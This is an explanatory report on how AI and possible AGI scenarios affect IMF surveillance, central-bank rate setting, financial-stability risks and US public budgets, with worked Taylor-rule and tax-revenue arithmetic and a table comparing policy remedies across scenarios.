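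The IMF gives countries most of its advice in regular, usually annual, reviews called Article IV consultations. In the IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), staff concentrated on the previous year's changes to taxes, tariffs, immigration and regulation. They estimated that technology investment, of which AI is only a part, had added about half a percentage point to growth in 2025, and they named labour-saving technology as one reason for weaker demand for workers. Their projection nevertheless has annual growth slowing from 2.5% in 2026 to 1.8% in 2030 and 2031, so it does not include an AI take-off. According to the IMF's press briefing transcript (2026), officials saw technology as one of several possible sources of faster growth but found its potential effect hard to quantify.

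This may change. In *Adapting the IMF to a Changing World* (IMF, July 2026), the IMF's strategy director, Christian Mumssen, described a review of how it advises its members. The review favours more scenarios and more advice on what to do if particular events occur, and would extend the *World Economic Outlook*'s use of scenarios to individual countries. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) lists AI among the areas the IMF has to decide how to prioritise.

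More scenarios would not necessarily mean AGI scenarios, because a country team could meet the new standard with an oil shock and a fall in share prices. The IMF's *Managing Shocks and Transformations* (2026), Georgieva's spring policy agenda, mentions work on social protection and taxes "given AI", but the scenarios it discusses concern the war in the Middle East.

### Why AI makes interest rates harder to set

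A central bank raises its interest rate when spending outruns what the economy can produce, because that pushes up prices. It cuts the rate when there is slack, meaning idle workers and machines. A well-known rule of thumb, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, is

policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustainably produce. If inflation is at its 2% target, the output gap is zero and the neutral real rate is 1%, the rule gives a policy rate of 3%. AI makes both the output gap and the neutral rate harder to judge.

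The gap changes over time because building data centres uses chips, electricity and construction workers now, while any productivity gains come later. If the boom pushes demand 1% above capacity, the rule gives an interest rate of 3.5%. If AI later raises capacity by 2% and demand stays where it is, the economy has 1% of slack and the rule gives 2.5%. A central bank that raises rates in the first phase may discourage the investment that would have produced the productivity gains. If it holds off and the gains never arrive, inflation rises.

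AI's effect on inflation also depends on expectations, which economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services and research to central banks, modelled in 2024. They found that if households and firms don't foresee the gains from AI, inflation falls at first because supply grows faster than demand. If households and firms do foresee the gains, they start spending their future income early and inflation rises straight away.

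Measuring slack is a separate difficulty. Central banks judge it largely from unemployment, and a common American rule of thumb is that one extra point of unemployment means output is about 2% below capacity. If unemployment rises by two points, the estimated output gap is −4%, and the interest-rate rule implies a cut from 3% to 1%. But if those people are out of work because machines running at full capacity now do their jobs, there is no output gap, and the cut would mainly raise prices. Barhoumi and colleagues make this point about runaway diffusion, where human employment has little to do with how much the economy can produce.

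The neutral rate can't be observed even in normal times. Korinek's Bank of England keynote described how AI could raise or lower it. If the neutral rate rises from 1% to 2% and the central bank doesn't notice, its policy rate will be a percentage point too low.

In the IMF's October scenarios, supply bottlenecks force the Federal Reserve to raise its rate, whereas a market crash would normally lead it to cut. A central bank that relied on a forecast averaging the two would do very little, which would be wrong in both cases. This is probably the best argument for central banks to use scenarios. It doesn't depend on AGI, and it holds even for those who think AI's effects will be small.

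### What central banks have said and done

Federal Reserve officials were early to use scenarios for AI. In a February 2025 speech, *Artificial Intelligence: Hypothetical Scenarios for the Future*, Fed governor Michael Barr described one future in which AI mainly helps people do their current jobs and another in which it transforms the economy. A year later he set out scenarios for the labour market, including one of rapid and widespread displacement. He also said the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason to lower interest rates, because heavy investment tends to raise the neutral rate.

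Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to succeed Jerome Powell as Fed chair, had called AI a significant disinflationary force in a *Wall Street Journal* article in November 2025. He and Barr could both be right about different years, since Barr was describing the investment phase and Warsh the productivity gains that follow. By October 2026, the Fed and the European Central Bank (ECB) had both begun raising rates, according to 葛's interview, though an energy shock from the Middle East was also pushing up prices.

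The ECB built scenarios into its strategy in June 2025. It named the growing use of AI among the structural changes that could make inflation more volatile, and committed to considering risks around its central projection, partly through scenario analysis. The Bank of England also took up scenarios, but for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2024 Ben Bernanke reviewed its forecasting and recommended publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. Those it has published since have mostly concerned stubborn inflation and weak demand. The Bank's June 2026 conference on AI and monetary policy covered transformative AI, but it doesn't commit the people who set interest rates to anything.

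Pan Gongsheng, governor of China's central bank, has described the same gap in timing between demand and supply. 杜 (2026), in *全球央行迎宏观调控新课题，潘功胜、IMF总裁共议AI挑战*, reports that the bank's monetary policy report for the second quarter of 2026 listed AI for the first time, alongside geopolitics, as an important influence on the world economy. *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, from SEACEN, a training centre for Asian central banks, recommends building explicit AI scenarios into regular policy discussions.

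Central banks have therefore accepted the method more readily than the AGI scenarios Korinek wanted them to apply it to. Barr's speeches come closest to applying it that way, but they were one governor's tentative thoughts and did not set out what the Fed would do in each scenario.

### Crashes and cyberattacks are different problems

Much of what officials call preparing for AI is preparing for a fall in AI share prices. The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in October 2025 that valuations of AI-focused companies looked stretched. In June 2026 the BIS warned, according to 杜's summary, that investors could pull out abruptly if productivity gains came late. The IMF estimated that circular financing among AI firms, in which an investor's money returns to it as orders for its products, had passed $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it funded by debt. Georgieva pointed out that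 the largest data-centre companies' share of investment-grade bond issues had risen from under 1% to 10% in two years.

On 5 November 2026, the main American share indices had their largest one-day falls since April 2025. 施 (2026) reported in *IMF总裁：各国央行需考量AI驱动增长或放缓* that analysts blamed both the midterm election results and overheated AI investment. The next day Georgieva told central banks to allow for a possible slowdown in AI-driven growth when deciding how to fight inflation.

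Cyberattacks are another concern. In April 2026, after a new Anthropic model led American regulators to call an emergency meeting with bank chiefs, Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not ready for AI's growing risks, according to Malay Mail's *IMF chief raises alarm over AI threats to global monetary system stability* (2026). AI well short of AGI could be enough for a seriously damaging attack on a payment system.

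Supervisors can prepare for a crash by requiring banks to hold more capital and limiting their exposure to any one group of companies. They can prepare for cyberattacks by testing whether banks can keep operating and restore their systems. Neither approach would help a government pay unemployment benefits if wages collapsed, or help a central bank interpret unemployment when machines do most of the work. In the workshop's slow-diffusion scenario, share prices crash in 2027 and expert-level AI arrives a few years later. Such a crash could mislead planners, because many people would take it as proof that AGI was a fantasy.

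Planning for AGI overlaps with work on nearer-term AI risks mainly in the need for better data. A supervisor who knows which banks have lent to AI firms, and how quickly other firms are adopting AI, can use that information to prepare for a crash and to spot faster automation early. But a ministry or central bank shouldn't count its cyber defences or bank stress tests as evidence that it has planned for AGI.

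### Georgieva's speech of 3 December 2026

At a conference that the IMF held with the People's Bank of China on 3 December 2026, Georgieva said that central banks may stop relying on single-path forecasts alone and increasingly use several scenarios, according to *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (葛, 2026). She said they should closely watch jobs, pay, productivity, financial conditions and inflation expectations, explain how they would react to new data, and be ready to change course. Her remark on forecasting was closer to a prediction than a demand. The IMF's chief economist was more direct at the same event, urging central banks to study AI's effects on productivity, supply and demand and to have policy responses ready, according to Yicai's *中国人民银行和国际货币基金组织联合举办“人工智能、货币政策和金融稳定”高级别会议* (2026).

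Georgieva raised three possibilities: demand outruns supply, productivity gains and changes in who receives income together hold inflation down, or AI disappoints and markets fall. The second could mean anything from a modest shift of income towards profits to the wage collapse in Korinek's model, and these outcomes would require very different public budgets.

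## 2026: what the scenarios would do to public budgets

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes the projections that the US Congress uses to judge taxes and spending. It aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law (CBO, January 2026). In its February baseline, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average economic growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

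AI plays a small part in these figures. CBO assumes that it will add 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). That sector is about three-quarters of the economy, so this amounts to roughly 0.075 points for the economy as a whole, close to Acemoglu's estimate.

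Even this small gain is unproven. Most of the pickup in US productivity growth came before generative AI arrived, and The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) warned that innovation affects productivity unpredictably. But 0.1 points looks low beside the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which economists expected labour productivity to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2030. CBO expects the whole economy's capacity to grow by only 2.1% a year over roughly the same period, and part of that comes from a larger workforce.

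Both objections are about the central estimate, so correcting it would not remove the need for scenarios.

### Could AI pay off the debt?

Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI and robots, has called these technologies "pretty much the only thing" that will solve the US debt crisis. In 2026 the United States owes 101% of GDP and is borrowing another 5.8% of GDP. At that rate of borrowing, GDP must grow by about 6% a year before adjusting for inflation to keep the debt from rising relative to GDP. CBO expects growth of around 4%. Faster growth would also shrink the deficit, so the extra growth needed is less than two percentage points, but it is still far more than CBO expects AI to contribute.

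Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimated how four AI scenarios would change federal debt by 2056. The economic growth in each scenario is on top of what CBO already assumes.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's baseline | None | – | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 126 |
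| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | About 126 |
| Many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

The last scenario has twice the extra growth of the two above it but saves the government no more money, because Dynan and colleagues assume an average tax rate of 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on all income of the richest fifth. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81% of GDP. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes that how governments tax capital matters more than whether they tax AI.

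Some of these savings may never appear. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 from revenue that grows faster. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. But Congress has in the past kept most spending outside the biggest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP, and if it does so again, much of the improvement will not happen.

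Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) are similarly cautious in their Brookings study, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. Bove (2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion, against a $3.1 trillion deficit in CBO's baseline. But five side effects could offset more than half of it. People might live longer and draw pensions for longer, displaced workers would need support, income would shift towards capital, interest rates would rise, and an AI arms race could push up defence spending. The deficit would then be about $2 trillion or more.

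John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that a boom with GDP growth of 3.3% a year would bring in an extra $216 billion in 2030, about a tenth of that year's projected deficit (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their present shares of income (TaxProf Blog, *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, 2026). In earlier Yale modelling, debt levelled off relative to GDP in the most optimistic case, which combined strong productivity growth with no mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026).

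### From automated tasks to GDP and jobs

In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, AI makes GDP 35% larger after 30 years. One scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* reaches nearly the same gain by 2030. Korinek and colleagues published that paper in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, where Korinek now works.

The model divides workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of American workers. In the extreme scenario, AI can do or help with half of the economy's tasks by 2030, and firms use it for 60% of the work in those tasks. AI is then involved in 30% of all work. It replaces the worker in 90% of those cases and helps in the rest, so 27% of all work passes from people to machines.

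Before AI, wages make up 60% of national income. Cutting that share by 27% lowers it by 16 percentage points, and other effects raise it by a little over one point, to 45.2%. GDP rises partly because the work gets cheaper and partly because higher returns attract investment. The capital stock is 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

Unemployment depends on how easily displaced workers can move to the other group and on how fast pay adjusts. A software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician, and pay in cognitive jobs falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive unemployment would be 2.6% instead of 17.9%, but cognitive wages would be 42% lower than without AI.

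| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
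| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI and ran the model with the median expectations, which gave results close to the substantial scenario. This is not evidence that the public's expectations are right.

The extreme scenario is still well short of AGI: AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and robots don't advance rapidly into physical work. The large wage gains outside cognitive occupations depend on the assumption about robots, since builders and electricians become scarce only if machines can't replace them. The model also leaves out financial crises, politics, and the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs. In the model, AI speeds up research a little, but that research doesn't automate more work.

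### Does the tax base collapse?

In a tax system that relies on labour, mass displacement could wipe out a significant part of government revenue, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The extreme scenario is a good test of this claim. Suppose a government takes 25% of labour income and 15% of capital income, which are illustrative rates close to those that Dynan and colleagues use for the richest fifth. With GDP without AI set at 100, revenue is

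without AI: 0.25 × 60 + 0.15 × 40 = 21.0

extreme scenario: 0.25 × 59.8 + 0.15 × 72.6 = 25.8.

Government revenue rises by 23%. GDP rises faster, by 32%, so revenue falls from 21% of GDP to 19.5%.

The economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) that labour income need not fall when the labour share does. If the share drops from 60% to 45% while the economy grows from 100 to 132, labour income stays about the same. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calculated that the labour share would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year before US tax revenue fell, and that growth would make up the loss a year later (ITIF, 2026). ITIF therefore advises against changing the tax base now. It also cites the fact that the labour share has barely moved in 73 years, which is weak evidence against a scenario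 that assumes a break with the past, but the extreme scenario does support its arithmetic.

Social insurance would face a problem that the total doesn't show. Taxes on labour bring in about 15 with or without AI, so a pension or unemployment fund financed by wage contributions would get no extra revenue while unemployment tripled.

Compensating the workers who lose income would also cost more than the new revenue. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI would take about 9% of GDP. In the example, that is nearly 12, while revenue rises by less than 5, so spending all the extra revenue on these workers would cover only about two-fifths of their loss.

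Tabarrok thinks the 9% figure overstates the difficulty. Over ten years, some accountants will retire and young people will choose nursing instead of accounting, so fewer workers will have to switch. Governments could also lower taxes on labour and raise them on consumption. He calculates that, with a labour share of 45%, shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP. But much of that relief would go to people outside the cognitive occupations, whose wages would already have risen by a third. None would go to the unemployed, who Tabarrok accepts would still need payments. As a precedent for rapid support, he cites American unemployment benefits in 2020, which were temporary and came to about 2.5% of GDP.

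The result is worse when Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with a much less responsive supply of capital. GDP rises by 21%, the labour share falls to 41.2% and the average wage falls to 9% below its path without AI. With the same tax rates, labour taxes bring in 12.5 instead of 15. Total revenue still rises, but only by 10%.

Profit shifting is a bigger threat. If companies move all the additional capital income to places where the government can't tax it, revenue in the original extreme scenario stays at 21, even though the economy is a third larger. If capital is also slow to expand, revenue drops to 18.5, which is 12% less than without AI.

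A country that imports its AI could lose revenue even without tax avoidance. Suppose its firms save 10 in wages, pay 6 of that to a foreign AI company and keep 4 as profit. The government loses 2.5 in labour tax and gains 0.6 in capital tax. Its revenue is 9% lower until the displaced workers find other jobs. Finance ministries outside the few countries that own the leading AI companies therefore have more reason to worry about their tax base than the American figures suggest.

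### Which remedies are useful in more than one future?

The table applies Korinek's test, whether a measure works tolerably well in every scenario, to the main proposals.

| Measure | If AI's effects are modest | If machines take over much of the work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | Useful | Useful, but benefits run out | Longer benefits can slow the search for work |
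| Other benefits not tied to a job | Useful | Essential | They need funding from outside wages |
| Wage insurance | Useful | No help to people who can't find work | It can weaken the search for better pay |
| Tax on consumption | Useful | Useful | It weighs on poorer households unless they get relief |
| Higher taxes on capital | Some revenue, less investment | A great deal of revenue | Capital can move abroad |
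| Tax on AI use | Discourages helpful uses | Possibly useful | AI use is hard to define |
| Public ownership stakes | Affordable if small | Give the public a share of profits | Investment losses, political meddling |
| Universal basic income | Very expensive | Possibly necessary | It is very expensive here too |

Unemployment insurance already exists, and claimants don't have to prove why they lost their jobs, which is useful because it is often unclear whether AI caused a layoff. The American programme for workers displaced by trade had low uptake partly because it required such proof, according to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), which argues for repairing unemployment insurance instead of creating an AI programme. The usual American benefit replaces about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone whose occupation is shrinking.

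The same trade programme offered workers aged 50 and over up to two years of the kind of wage insurance that Autor favours. It is closed to people who lost their jobs after June 2022, and reviving it would do little under AGI. Separating health cover from employment would help in more scenarios, and the IMF's workshop also recommended loosening the link between social insurance and jobs.

Consumption taxes hold up best. They don't depend on the labour share or on where an AI company books its profits, and capital owners pay them when they spend their wealth. Korinek and Lockwood expect capital's share of income to approach 100% and governments to rely increasingly on consumption taxes, using them to fund a basic income. But in an article for Brookings they also describe a later stage in which AI companies run themselves and reinvest nearly everything in data centres and power plants. People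 would consume only a small part of what the economy produced, and companies would report little profit, so a government would have to tax capital or AI itself. They present this as a hypothetical case for testing tax systems.

A tax on AI use could apply to computing power or to tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill for use. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that such a tax suits only a future in which AI works largely without people. The modest scenario supports this argument, because half of its AI use helps workers and a token tax would discourage that half too. The tax policy institute ITEP (2026) endorses no single AI tax and sets out several options, including stronger taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

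Basic income is the clearest example of a measure suited only to the extreme scenario. Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. If federal revenue, now $5.6 trillion, rose by 23% as in the example, the extra $1.3 trillion would cover about a quarter of the cost.

A public investment fund is easier to start small. It could buy shares in a broad range of companies and expand if capital's share of income rose. Dynan and colleagues note that companies have many ways to avoid taxes but little reason to avoid paying their shareholders. They also warn that if governments wait, owners of capital may become powerful enough to block such a fund. However, a fund that borrows to invest would lose money in a crash. Much of the gain from AI may also arise in private companies before the public can buy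 their shares.

Dynan and colleagues also suggest passing laws now that take effect only if certain conditions are met. For example, support for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed above a threshold, and share purchases could begin if capital's share of income passed a set level. This costs almost nothing while the conditions aren't met, which makes it the closest match to Korinek's idea of scenario planning. The thresholds would need to be chosen carefully, because an ordinary recession could also trigger the support for displaced workers.

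### What AI company leaders propose

Several people who profit from AI have called for higher taxes or wider ownership. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has urged billionaires to support well-designed progressive taxes, warning that otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, has asked whether the United States should tax capital gains like ordinary income. Their proposals are more credible because both men would probably pay more tax under them. But predictions of enormous profits for capital also help AI companies raise money, so the two men's support for a tax is not independent evidence that governments will need it.

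Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, wants more people to own shares so that AI does not widen inequality. BlackRock manages investments, so it stands to gain if more people invest. Anthropic has published nine categories of policy ideas, ranging from worker training and social services to taxes and faster permits, without endorsing any as the best. Faster permits would also help Anthropic get the data centres and power it needs.
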